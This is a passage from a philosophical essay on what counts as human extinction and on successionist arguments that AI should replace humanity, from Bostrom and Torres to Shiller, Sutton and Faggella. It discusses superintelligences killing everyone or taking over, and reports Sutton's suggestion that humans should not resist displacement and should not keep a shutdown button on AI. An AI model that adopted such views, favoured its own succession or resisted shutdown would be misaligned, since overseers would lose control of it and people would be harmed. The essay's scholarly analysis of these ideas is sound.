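The narrow definition also has no name for the death of our last successors. Suppose that posthumans replace us, flourish for a million years and then lose a war against aliens. Torres's types all depend on what happens when the last *Homo sapiens* dies, which would be long before the war. Yet many people would think the death of the posthumans a much greater loss than the earlier change of species. Bostrom did list conquest by aliens in 2002, classing it as a whimper because destroying a civilization spread across many galaxies would take so long.

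If everyone freely stopped having children, Torres would call the result final extinction, whether or not anyone regretted it. Bostrom mentions the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters hope for this outcome, and thinks it very unlikely to succeed. Whether he would count the outcome as an existential disaster depends on a judgement of value, since he says it should not count as one if it really were better not to exist.

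### Why never becoming posthuman counts as a catastrophe

A crunch need not kill anyone. A stable world government might keep billions of people healthy and content for millions of years while preventing further technological progress, and Bostrom would still classify it alongside nuclear annihilation. In 2002 he called a risk "terminal" if it would annihilate its victims or cripple them so badly that they could no longer live the sort of life they aspire to. For an individual, his examples are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. (Torres uses "terminal" differently.) A prisoner who will never be released is alive but has lost most of what their life could have been, and Bostrom sees a humanity that can never develop further in much the same way.

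The loss, then, is the difference between the future we get and the futures we could have had. Greaves and MacAskill's figures give an idea of the scale. An Earthbound future without digital minds might contain 10^14 lives, and a galactic one with digital minds 10^45. If every life in both were equally good, the Earthbound future would contain

10^14 / 10^45 = 10^−31

of the value of the galactic one. Anyone who measures catastrophe by lost potential, and who accepts numbers like these, will find that an ordinary human history that runs its full course forfeits almost everything.

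Bostrom similarly writes that we cannot avoid existential disaster without technology, since failing to develop advanced technology would itself be such a disaster. In 2013 he added that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might also be an existential catastrophe. For Bostrom, a permanent, worldwide ban on creating posthumans might therefore be a disaster we ought to prevent, whereas someone who uses the narrow definition might welcome the ban because it would remove one way *Homo sapiens* could disappear.

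On one version of this view, which Bostrom raises without endorsing, even delay can be a catastrophe. Many people want not to die and would like the chance to become posthuman. If a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people alive now, a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a shriek, because it would come too late for most of them unless medicine kept them alive or cryonics preserved them. The deaths of about 150,000 people a day would then be part of an existential disaster already under way.

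The comparison with a prisoner is weakest where people do not want to leave. Bostrom's example of a crunch is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition people to be satisfied with their lives. Such satisfaction plausibly does not make up for what they have lost. But a society could know what posthuman life would be like, debate it for centuries and decide against it. Its members would be living the sort of life they aspire to. Anyone who calls their choice a catastrophe has to say that humanity's potential is worth fulfilling even if no human wants to fulfil it.

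### Torres's good and bad extinctions

Torres once argued for something close to the broad view. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (January 2015), Torres, then still a transhumanist, compared Bostrom's definition of an existential risk with a simpler one: anything that threatens to end our species. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge used the simpler definition on its website.

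To challenge that definition, Torres imagined natural selection turning us, over millions of years, into a new species called *Gedanken experimentus*, after the German term for a thought experiment. Its members are wiser, fitter, more intelligent and more altruistic than we have ever been. They invent technologies powerful enough to destroy the universe and find a way to ensure that nobody ever uses them that way. *Homo sapiens* is gone, so the simpler definition would count this as an existential catastrophe, even though it looks like very good news. Torres called this the Problem of Good Extinction.

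Torres's example supports the same conclusion as Bostrom's argument and has the same limits. The new species is better than us in every respect that most people care about, and the change happens so slowly that it need not harm anyone. The example shows that the end of *Homo sapiens* is not always a disaster, but it is little help in judging successors that are better in some ways and worse in others, or that arrive within a single lifetime.

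Torres then raised the Problem of Bad Extinction against Bostrom's definition. In this scenario, scientists upload the mind of a religious extremist to a supercomputer, where it makes many copies of itself that all share his beliefs. The copies think much faster than we do, improve themselves repeatedly and become superintelligent. They quickly kill every human being, then settle the cosmos, grow enormously rich and live happily from then on. Under Bostrom's definition, this is not an existential catastrophe, because Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and fulfilled its potential, at least as transhumanists understand that potential.

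Bostrom could reply that a civilization of extremists would not fulfil our potential, since he lists a takeover by a single upload as a shriek. But Torres has stipulated that the extremists' future goes extremely well by transhumanist standards. Bostrom could instead appeal to his own suggestion that a desirable future has to include the people alive now, in which case killing all of them would be a shriek whatever the killers went on to achieve.

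The word "potential" is part of the problem. Torres pointed out that a transhumanist will measure potential by things like productivity and information processing, while an anarcho-primitivist, who thinks humans should return to hunting and gathering, will measure it by how far we have gone back to nature. No fact could settle their disagreement. "Intelligent life" is vague too. If humans died out in a long volcanic winter and chimpanzees survived, someone could argue that intelligent life had survived.

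To repair the definition, Torres tentatively proposed that an existential catastrophe is one that befalls "either our current population or any future population that we care about". Under this definition, the extremist uploads cause a catastrophe because they kill the current population, but *Gedanken experimentus* does not, as long as we would want to become it. The weakness is the word "we". Transhumanists may care deeply about a future population of uploads that other people don't care about, so whether losing those uploads was an existential catastrophe would depend on who was judging.

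In the same essay, Torres wrote that transhumanism "explicitly promotes the extinction of our species". Torres did not mean this as a criticism at the time, though it later became one.

### Whether any intelligent machine would count

Bostrom's definition of humanity has an odd result if we take it literally. Torres (2025) concludes that if a superintelligent AI killed everyone, the AI would itself count as "humanity" because it is intelligent and comes from Earth, so human extinction would not have happened.

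If Bostrom said that a computer program isn't alive and so isn't intelligent *life*, he would also exclude uploads, which he plainly thinks could be part of a good posthuman future. His 2002 paper is inconsistent about machines. It lists a badly programmed superintelligence as a possible bang, in which the machine turns the solar system into a giant calculator to answer a question and kills the person who asked it. A bang requires intelligent life to go extinct, so the machine can't count as intelligent life here. But the paper also lists a flawed superintelligence as a possible shriek, in which some form of posthumanity exists, and a note on crunches implies that a sufficiently advanced superintelligence would count as a form of posthumanity. Another note describes posthumans as beings that "we might one day be able to become", which does not fit a machine built from scratch.

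Still, Torres's conclusion is less damaging than it sounds, because Bostrom's account allows for existential catastrophes that aren't extinctions. An AI that killed us and filled the galaxy with calculators or paperclips would destroy nearly all the potential for desirable development, which his 2013 definition explicitly counts as an existential catastrophe. Counting the AI as part of humanity would mean the disaster was no longer classed as human extinction, but Bostrom would have just as strong a reason to prevent it.

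Ord's condition and Greaves and MacAskill's condition exclude the oddest cases. If moral status requires consciousness, a machine that feels nothing is not human in Greaves and MacAskill's sense, and humanity would be extinct if such a machine killed everyone and left no other successors. Ord's condition gives the same result for a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons. It is much harder to say whether any actual AI system could meet either condition.

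Neither condition seems to exclude the extremist uploads. They are conscious and have at least as much moral status as the man they came from, so they are human on Greaves and MacAskill's definition. They also seem to be moral agents, unless Ord requires agents to act well, which would exclude many people too. Torres writes that if an AI with the right moral status exterminated our species, the broad definition would make the extermination "more like genocide than omnicide" (the killing of everyone).

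Greaves and MacAskill come close to this classification. They discuss an AI that takes over the world and might eliminate human beings under the heading of outcomes other than extinction, because the AI might go on to settle the stars with a vast workforce of other AIs, whose lives would matter morally. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* would call the same event extinction, because it counts humanity as extinct once all living members of *Homo sapiens* have disappeared. Greaves and MacAskill still treat the takeover as harmful. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction at no less than 0.1 per cent over the coming century, an estimate they call highly conservative.

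Moral status does not guarantee a good life either. The AI's workers might be trillions of conscious beings who are miserable until the stars burn out. Humanity in the broad sense would then be more numerous than ever, but its survival would be horrifying.

To exclude the extremist uploads, a definition would have to consider how successors came to replace us, and none of the three does. The word "descendants" doesn't exclude them either, since a child who murders his parents is still their child. Defenders of the broad definition can answer that we can condemn the murder of 8 billion people without calling it "extinction".

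## The view that humanity ends when human beings do

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’*, a paper in the philosophy journal The Monist, that humanity cannot exist without human beings. She would call the murder of 8 billion people human extinction even if the killers were conscious, clever and descended from us. But she also rejects the view that humanity is just *Homo sapiens*. She thinks human beings are necessary for humanity but not sufficient, so humanity could end while billions of people are still alive.

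### Why the survival of the species is not enough

She begins with the dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings taken together. This definition makes it easy to say when humanity has gone extinct, but she describes three cases in which she thinks it gives the wrong answer.

In the first, Last Man Standing, a catastrophe spares one man and one woman, who cannot rebuild the population. A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, should prefer this to an empty planet so long as the two have lives worth living. Finneron-Burns suspects that most of us would wonder what the point of their survival was. Two happy survivors would hardly comfort people who work to prevent extinction. And if two people are too few to make up humanity, it is hard to say how many would be enough, just as it is hard to say how many grains of sand make a heap. She takes this as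 a sign that when we ask whether humanity has survived, we are not asking how many people are left.

In her second case, the Stupid Virus, everyone loses the ability to reason. This case is a problem for people who think extinction would be terrible mainly because it would cut short the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. The virus would cut these short just as completely, so such people have no reason to prefer it to extinction.

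In the Hell on Earth scenario, every human being leads a wretched life, perhaps because of a climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government. Extinction would at least end the suffering and spare later generations. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would not say humanity had survived in this scenario either.

It seems doubtful that humanity ends in Hell on Earth, where human beings survive without flourishing. A prison camp is full of human beings, and their humanity is a large part of why the camp is an outrage. Flourishing might be part of what humanity is, or only part of what makes humanity worth preserving. Finneron-Burns draws this distinction when she discusses Frick, who thinks we have reason to want humanity to survive "in a flourishing state". She finds it unclear which he means. If flourishing only gives humanity its value, humanity survives in Hell on Earth but has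 lost what made it worth preserving.

The other two cases allow a similar reply. Bostrom can call each an existential catastrophe without calling it extinction, because his concept of existential catastrophe covers more than dying out. The three cases make it very plausible that we want more than the bare survival of our species, but we need not conclude that humanity has ended whenever we fail to get more.

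### The uploads case

If the three cases lack abilities, achievements and flourishing, perhaps humanity consists of those things. Finneron-Burns tests this idea by imagining that all of us have uploaded our minds to machines, or that artificial intelligence has become conscious. The machines are cultured, make scientific discoveries and have emotions. They don't catch diseases, so they may live longer than we do. They have no nerves, so they feel no physical pain, though they probably still feel emotional pain. They may also need to work so little that they have far more time for games.

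These machines have everything that was missing from the earlier cases. She points out that if that is enough for humanity to continue, it is not clear why we should try so hard to keep *Homo sapiens* going. Our species will almost certainly die out eventually. We might do better to make sure that science, art and happiness pass to something else first, for instance by building conscious machines.

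Finneron-Burns expects many people to resist this conclusion because they want human beings to be the ones who reason, make culture and flourish. She therefore defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", and concludes that it has ended in all four cases.

| Case | What remains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Last Man Standing | Two people who can reason | Flourishing, and any prospect of scientific or cultural progress |
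| Stupid Virus | Human bodies | Reason, and the culture that depends on it |
| Hell on Earth | People who can reason | Flourishing |
| Uploads or conscious AI | Reason, culture and flourishing | Human bodies |

Only the last row counts as extinction on Greaves and MacAskill's narrow definition, and no row does on their broad definition if the machines have a moral status comparable to ours. Humanity as Finneron-Burns defines it is therefore much easier to lose than humanity on either of their definitions. It might also be easier to regain, since the people in Hell on Earth could overthrow their government and flourish again.

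Humanity in her sense is something more than the people who make it up, so its good and theirs can conflict. Preventing a climate catastrophe so that humanity survives might require sacrifices that make people suffer badly, and she is unsure whether that could be worth it. She does not mention that, by her definition, humanity would end anyway if the sacrifices made everyone wretched for long enough.

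Finneron-Burns also draws the stronger conclusion that once no humans are left, the survival of other intelligent life is no better than extinction. This is much harder to accept than her definition. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) imagines billions of minds running on computers long after the last human organism has died. The minds derive from scans of human brains, and each has a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. He expects many of us to value this outcome very differently from human extinction as we usually picture it, and he asks whether these people might still be human in some meaningful sense.

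Someone could agree that humanity ends with the last human body and still think that a planet of flourishing machines would be far better than a dead one, though worse than one of flourishing humans. It also matters whether an upload is the same person as the human it came from. If it is, uploading might not have killed anyone.

### What matters to us and what matters to the universe

Finneron-Burns acknowledges that including human bodies in the definition does not explain why they matter. For that she turns to the philosopher Bernard Williams and his essay "The Human Prejudice". It may matter to us that humans rather than robots write the symphonies, because we feel a kinship with our own kind, even though it makes no difference from a cosmic point of view.

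Williams wanted to defend the widespread belief that being human makes a basic moral difference. Some philosophers call this belief a prejudice like racism or sexism. In the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, a note on a lecture of the same title, he replies that these critics are trying to "project human attitudes onto the universe".

The critics seem to be taking a neutral point of view, from which humans count for no more than any other beings with the same abilities. According to Williams, nobody has that point of view. The universe has no point of view from which humans matter more than machines or matter equally, so we have to judge what is important from our own point of view as humans.

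Anyone who follows Williams has to give up the idea, held by some of humanity's other defenders, that the universe would be poorer without us. Torres calls the case for this idea the "argument from cosmic significance", and it is based on Ord's point about our ability to respond to moral reasons. Those who follow Williams can still say that we would lose something we care about.

Wanting human beings to have a future could be like wanting a small language to survive. Its speakers may badly want their grandchildren to speak it without believing it is better than the larger language replacing it. Learning that people can write equally good poems in the larger language would not reassure them.

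Near the end of his essay, Williams imagines benevolent, fair-minded and very well-informed aliens who conclude that things would go better if they removed us. A human who accepted their reasoning might feel bound to help them. Williams thinks the rest of us could fairly ask such a person which side they were on.

### Whether this is a prejudice

The attitude that Williams defends is usually called speciesism. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* define it as treating the mere fact of being human as a reason for preferential treatment. In one of Williams's examples, the fact that a human being is trapped in a burning building is enough to give us a reason to help, before we know anything about the person's intelligence or character.

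An obvious objection is that a racist could say the same about race, admitting that it means nothing to the universe but insisting that it matters to him. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams against the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer. Savulescu argues that Williams underestimates how similar speciesism is to racism and sexism, and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. He also objects that Williams relies on internalism, a disputed theory which says, roughly, that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about.

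Williams answers in part that racists seldom rest their case on race alone. They usually add false claims that the people they look down on are stupid or dangerous. "It's a human being", by contrast, works as a reason without such support. People do argue differently in the two cases, but this does not show that favoring humans is justified, because a more candid racist could drop the false claims and remain a racist.

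The charge of prejudice has a better answer when the subject is extinction, because wanting human beings to continue doesn't require thinking that anyone else's suffering matters less. Someone can believe that a conscious machine's pain is exactly as bad as ours and still hope that there will be people in a thousand years. Deciding not to build a race of successors also doesn't wrong any successor, since none exists yet. The charge would be much more serious if conscious machines existed and keeping humanity going meant harming them.

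The appeal to what matters to us is also weak because it depends on what we happen to care about. If Mantella is right that few people in the West would mind leaving *Homo sapiens* behind, or if a later generation comes to feel that way, Williams's distinction gives those people no reason to reconsider.

### Humanity's final value

Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, gives an argument that does not depend on anyone's feelings of kinship. He compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is to maximize the number of happy lives. The other, which he favours, is that humanity has "final value", meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. Great works of art, cultures and natural wonders may be valuable in the same way, and someone who properly appreciates such things will want them to last.

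Frick's view fits a common preference better than counting happy lives does. Suppose many trillions of people could either all live at once, after which humanity would die out, or live one generation after another over a very long time. If only the number of happy lives matters, the two histories are equally good, but most people would much prefer the longer one. Frick's view can explain this preference because cherishing and protecting a thing does not commit us to wanting more things like it. For example, we can want the Great Sphinx of Giza to survive without wanting a second one.

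Finneron-Burns replies that humans, unlike the Sphinx, die. If Frick means that individual humans have final value, then respecting that value does not require us to create more of them, and humanity could die out through a lack of births. Frick has told her that he does not intend this. She thinks humanity is more like a forest. A person who wants to preserve a forest does not have to plant other forests, but must make sure new trees replace the old ones.

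Humanity's final value does not by itself show that its future members have to be human, since machines might have every capacity that Frick lists as special about humanity. Frick needs a further idea to favour human beings, and Mogensen takes one from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something better. For example, few people would destroy a fine painting to make room for a slightly better one.

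Cohen distinguished two forms of this attitude. We may value a thing because of its relationship to us, as with a grandmother's ring, or we may value a particular thing for what it is, regardless of its relationship to us. Finneron-Burns's appeal to kinship resembles the first form, and Frick's argument resembles the second. Either form could explain why bodies matter. Mogensen observes that people who want to conserve humanity will naturally define it by mental and physical similarity to people alive today, which would exclude descendants who were radically alien.

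He doubts that this supports human survival as strongly as its defenders believe. Cohen meant his bias to protect things that are valuable on the whole, and humans are capable of great evil as well as great art. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be "a special tragedy" if humankind ended. Conservation may also be a reason against preserving humanity, because we are destroying a great many species and ecosystems that may be worth preserving for their own sake. Over the past 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have gone extinct at rates at least as high as those during the five great mass extinctions.

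A more technical problem arises for people who think that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Frick's approach should suit them, since it gives them a reason to want future generations that doesn't depend on their happiness. But humanity's survival also adds billions of people to the world. On the usual way of working out this kind of neutrality, adding people can cancel out a good that comes with them, so that the combined result is again neither better nor worse. Humanity might then have final value without its survival being better overall.

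Torres has some sympathy for a view of this general kind, called "humanism". In the article on superintelligence, Torres calls humanism a further-loss view, which implies that something about Being Extinct is bad, but doesn't define it further. The name suggests that the loss is a human one. Torres also counts transhumanism as a further-loss view, but there the loss is the posthuman future we would never reach. Torres quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler on what would disappear with us, including graceful dancing, family celebrations and hilarious jokes.

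The equivalence views that Torres thinks are closest to the truth give no reason to oppose a painless replacement of our species that everyone had freely accepted, but a view like humanism could provide one.

### Fanciullo's objection

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that we should be suspicious of any value humanity supposedly has beyond the welfare of the people in it. He criticizes Frick, Scheffler, and Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard. Kaczmarek and Beard think that letting humanity die out would wrong past people who made sacrifices for the future. All of them also accept that welfare matters, and none would want humanity to go on for ever if every future life would be miserable. The additional value must therefore have some limit, and Fanciullo asks what it is.

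He imagines a series of futures. At one end every life is barely worth living, and at the other every life is barely not worth living. Between them, one life at a time switches from good to bad. He gives no figures, but they make the argument easier to follow. Suppose there will be 1,000 future people, each with a welfare of either +1 or −1, and that *k* of them have bad lives. Total welfare is then 1,000 − 2*k*. Let V be the additional value of humanity's existence and let extinction count as zero. Survival is better than extinction when

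V + 1,000 − 2*k* > 0, or *k* < 500 + V/2.

Someone who cares only about welfare sets V at zero and prefers survival whenever fewer than 500 lives are bad. That threshold rises to 550 if V is 100, and to 650 if V is 300. Fanciullo assumes that extinction would be better than a future in which all the lives are bad, so V must be below 1,000. Nothing seems to determine its exact value below that limit, so any choice looks arbitrary.

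Frick and the others could say that humanity has its additional value, V, only when total welfare is not negative. That avoids the arbitrary cut-off, but V then makes a difference only when exactly 500 lives are bad, so that welfare alone would leave survival and extinction tied. Fanciullo thinks such a small role hardly fits the claim that humanity has ultimate value.

Survival and extinction might also sometimes be only roughly equal in value. It seems wrong to call either Einstein or Bach the greater genius, and one more good paper by Einstein would not have made him the greater one. Similarly, a wide range of futures might be neither better nor worse than extinction. But that range also has to end somewhere before all 1,000 lives are bad, and the choice of where looks just as arbitrary.

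Fanciullo concedes that he has not shown the additional value to be unreal. It may have a definite size that we cannot discover. His complaint would also apply to many values that most people accept. Nobody can say exactly how much pain would be worth enduring to save Shakespeare's works, but few conclude that they have no value apart from the pleasure they give.

The alternative he prefers, that only the sum of welfare counts, also has a problem. In an abstract published by Queen's University in Canada, the philosopher Owen Clifton points out that a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, for example by having far more people. Yet losing the utopia seems terrible, and losing the dystopia much less so. The view cannot explain this difference.

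Fanciullo also compares human survival only with a future with nobody in it. When the alternative is replacement, V can matter a great deal, even if humanity has it only when welfare is not negative. Suppose that human beings would have a total welfare of 800, and that V is 300. Replacing us would then be an improvement only if our successors had a total above 1,100, whereas a total above 800 would be enough if V were zero. We still could not say why V should be 300 rather than 200.

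### Evolution into a new species

Finneron-Burns discusses ordinary evolution only in a footnote. If *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species of *Homo*, she writes, most scholars of existential risk would presumably not think that humanity had gone extinct, or that anything very bad had happened. She takes this as further evidence that people do not care about the species as such, a position close to Bostrom's. She also expects the new species to have greater capacities than ours, but evolution does not guarantee that, since natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, the people of the year 802,701 are small, childlike and dim because life has become too easy. On Finneron-Burns's definition, humanity would have ended by then if these people had lost their reason and culture.

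A cleverer species is harder for her to classify, because she thinks humanity requires human bodies but doesn't specify how human they must be. If "human" covers the whole genus *Homo*, a new species of *Homo* would still have human bodies, and humanity would continue. If it covers only *Homo sapiens*, as in most of her paper, humanity would end at whatever point taxonomists decided to change the species name.

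Kinship does not settle the question either. Each generation would feel close to the one before, but we might feel nothing for descendants a million years away. A conservative in Cohen's sense might regard such a change as a loss even if nobody noticed it. The loss would resemble the slow disappearance of a language in which every generation understands its parents.

Mogensen mentions another approach, for people who care more about the values that will govern the future than about bodies. They could count even very strange descendants as human if each step from us to them could be endorsed for good reasons. This would exclude Torres's extremist uploads, which took over by killing everyone, and could include the wise and altruistic *Gedanken experimentus*. But it could also include machines, if people had good reasons for every step towards handing the world over to them. Even then, Finneron-Burns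 would say that humanity had ended when the last human being died.

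## The view that replacement by machines would be good

Successionists think it would be good for AI to take humanity's place. Some of them agree with Finneron-Burns that humanity would end if this happened. Others say that humanity would live on in the machines, as parents are said to live on in their children. The roboticist Hans Moravec described the replacement in both ways in his 1988 book *Mind Children*.

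### Moravec's mind children

Moravec compared the machines of his time to newborns that need constant parental care. He expected them to become as complex as we are within a century, and eventually to go beyond everything we know. According to the Social Science Research Council's description of his book, he thought machines would match humans within forty years, by about 2028, in reasoning and in perceiving and changing their surroundings.

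Despite this family imagery, Moravec also writes that the human race will have been "swept away by the tide of cultural change", usurped by its artificial progeny. He denies that this is oblivion, because the world that follows will be "postbiological", not empty. In Torres's terms, he does not expect final extinction, but he welcomes terminal extinction. He did so openly in a 1989 article, quoted in Torres's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* in Truthdig, where he called himself an author who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century".

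He also had a practical reason for building successors. In remarks quoted by Elon University, he says that evolution fitted us to live in villages of up to 200 relatives and friends, but we now live in cities of millions and do unnatural work that we have to learn. He thinks giving up technology would be worse, because most of us would starve. He therefore wants to speed up our evolution by changing ourselves and by building "robot children" suited to the new conditions. This is a better argument for changing people than for replacing them, because a robot that thrives in a huge city doesn't make life there easier for humans.

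The comparison with children explains why someone might not mind being outlived. Most parents hope that their children will outlive them, and people don't see that as usurpation. But ordinary children continue the human race, whereas if Moravec's machines replaced us there would be no more human children. Someone who is content to be outlived by their own children may still object to that.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

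The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a 2017 paper in the journal *Bioethics*, gives a detailed argument that we should let machines replace us. We can reconstruct it as follows:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to build them without the defects that evolution gave us, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
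3. The land, energy and materials that keep humans alive would support better lives if we spent them on such beings.
4. We should make life much better for future generations whenever this would cost us comparatively little, even if our choice changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out in reasonable comfort, so replacement would cost us comparatively little.
6. Humanity has no irreplaceable value great enough to outweigh the gain.
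7. Therefore, once we can build such beings, we should bring about our own extinction and devote our resources to them.

Shiller takes premises 1 and 2 for granted, and premise 6 is implicit in his replies to objections. He calls premise 4 the Future Beneficence Principle, and his argument for it starts from a case. Most people accept that it would be wrong to go on heating the planet for our own economic gain, even though the people who suffered would not have existed otherwise. So we should not make the future much worse for a small benefit to ourselves. Shiller thinks that anyone who accepts this should also accept a duty to make the future much better by making a small sacrifice.

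A choice that determines who will exist neither worsens nor improves anyone's life. It brings about one population instead of another. This is a problem for the possible reply that it is wrong to make people's lives worse but permissible not to improve them. If we may not choose the worse-off population to gain a little, it is hard to see why we may choose it to avoid a small sacrifice. Shiller adds that most large policies will do some harm in the far future. If benefits to future people didn't count, such harms might rule out policies that do far more good.

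Shiller also borrows from Savulescu, who argues that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one whose life they expect to go best. Shiller sees no reason to exclude artificial children from that choice.

Shiller's proposal involves no force or suicide, and nobody would be barred from having children. Each generation might be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. Shiller leaves open whether we have an obligation to do this, and says only that it would be the "good and decent thing" for our species to do. In a footnote, he considers a stronger thesis about as plausible, namely that we should also replace all animal life on Earth to end the suffering of wild animals.

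Shiller thus welcomes terminal extinction, as long as we have successors. Final extinction would defeat his purpose, because nobody would be left to enjoy the better lives. Normative extinction would also defeat it if the successors lacked the consciousness that he assumes they need for a good life.

### Which premises his critics would reject

Sceptics about machine consciousness would reject premise 1. Shiller thinks it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created a conscious machine, but he points out that this doubt does not affect the moral question. Someone appalled by his conclusion would presumably still be appalled if engineers one day removed the doubt.

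Premise 2 may hold for the first machines and fail for later ones. The philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) point out in *Human Extinction and AI* that machines able to learn may develop behaviour nobody planned, and that competition for scarce energy could make them aggressive. Bostrom raises a similar worry in his story of the hobbyists, which is that machines that devoted no resources to enjoyment might outcompete those that did.

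Many transhumanists would object to premise 3, because we could spend the resources on improving ourselves. Shiller replies that our bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair, so starting from scratch will probably be easier. He adds that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. That is a good reply to people who hope for better medicine or genetic engineering, but uploads would need no farmland. If uploading preserved the people who went through it, humans might get the better lives themselves.

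Anyone who thinks we owe future generations very little would reject premise 4, but Shiller calls this view extreme and says few people hold it. Premise 5 is easier to dispute, because many people want children and grandchildren, and giving them up would be a large sacrifice. Shiller would let these people have children, but if enough of them did, humanity would shrink without dying out.

Frick, Finneron-Burns and Williams would contest premise 6. Shiller doesn't discuss their arguments, but he considers the claim that humans are worth keeping for the sake of diversity, as we might want to keep gorillas and blue whales. He replies that artificial beings could vary far more than we do and that, if that isn't enough, we could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities.

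This concession matters more than Shiller suggests. The highest of the estimates of a viable human population that Torres cites is 40,000. On a planet able to support 10 billion people, keeping 40,000 would take

40,000 / 10,000,000,000 = 0.0004 per cent

of the resources. The machines could have the other 99.9996 per cent. The argument from resources is therefore a strong reason to shrink humanity but a very weak one to finish it off, and even a modest value for humanity's survival would outweigh it. With the 40,000 still alive, no extinction of any of Torres's types would have happened.

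Frick might struggle to object to this, since valuing humanity for its own sake does not require him to want more humans. A small, flourishing community with reason and culture would also seem to meet Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity. Torres would still object, because the humanists Torres sides with in Truthdig oppose posthumans marginalizing our species as well as replacing it.

Shiller himself says that readers may treat the argument as a reductio, a reason to give up one of its assumptions.

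### Page, Sutton and the idea of offspring

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is perhaps the most famous person associated with successionism, but the evidence for his view is second-hand. In 2015 he argued about AI with Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, recounts Page's position in his book *Life 3.0*. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Tegmark recalled Page describing digital life as the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page also thought things would almost certainly go well if we let digital minds be free and did not try to stop or enslave them. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes an account in which Page called Musk a "specieist" and Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human.

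Page does not say in any of these remarks that humans will disappear, and free digital minds could share the world with billions of us. Torres, writing in Truthdig, nevertheless counts Page, like Shiller, among those who would welcome terminal extinction. The quotations support only the weaker conclusion that Page welcomes successors, and so rejects final extinction, and seems not to think that a good future has to belong to *Homo sapiens*. They don't show whether he would mind normative extinction, though his talk of "minds" suggests that he expects more than clever machinery.

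The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025, has explained his view at greater length. In an interview that September with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking that succession is inevitable:

- No government or organization gives humanity a unified point of view.
- Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
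- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

All four claims are about who will have power, so humans could survive even if the claims are true. Gorillas still exist, although humans have far more power than they do. Sutton's conclusion is also broader than replacement by machines, because he expects power to pass either to AI or to AI-augmented humans.

It also doesn't follow that succession would be good. Sutton welcomes it because it would move the universe from replication to design. Plants and animals, including humans, copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas we design AIs, which will design others. He considers design one of the four great stages of the universe and thinks we should be proud of the move to it.

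He told Patel that we can choose whether to consider AIs part of humanity. We could call them our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or decide that they are not us and be horrified. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that we would not happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis. Kinship therefore does not make a succession good by itself, and we would still need to know what the offspring valued and how they came to power.

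Sutton's remarks about people now alive are hard to reconcile. He told Patel that any change should be voluntary. Yet Truthdig quotes an earlier statement by him that AIs might "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay in which Sutton is asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. He begins his answer by saying that he sees nothing sacred about human DNA. In the same essay he compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

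If succession is inevitable, people can at most agree to how it happens. And if humanity has no unified point of view, as Sutton says, it is unclear who could agree on everyone's behalf.

Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Sutton as saying that biological extinction is "not the point", because the light of humanity can go on "without meat humans". He therefore accepts terminal extinction but rejects final extinction. He includes consciousness in that light, if somewhat casually, so he would probably see normative extinction as a loss. Unlike Moravec, who writes that the human race will be swept away, Sutton thinks what matters about humanity could survive.

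Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement on AI risk, told Jacobin that Page and Sutton wanted to play "dice with humanity's future" and that this should be a crime. He objects to a few people gambling with everyone's lives. This objection would be much weaker against Shiller's proposal if people all over the world freely accepted it and could see beforehand that the machines' lives were good.

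### Faggella's worthy successor and the fate of living people

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur and AI market researcher, organizes events and interviews about what he calls a "worthy successor". In a 2025 WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines this as an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly prefer it, rather than humanity, to "determine the future path of life itself".

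By this definition, a worthy successor takes over our decisions but doesn't necessarily replace us on Earth. It could govern the world and take good care of the people in it. A 2026 essay from Forethought also favours a future where we hand important moral decisions to AI. That would not require humans to die out either.

Faggella goes further. Sigal Samuel attended his September 2025 symposium in New York and describes it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and create forms of bliss and moral value that we cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? He didn't want our moral hopes tied to "23 chromosomes" for ever.

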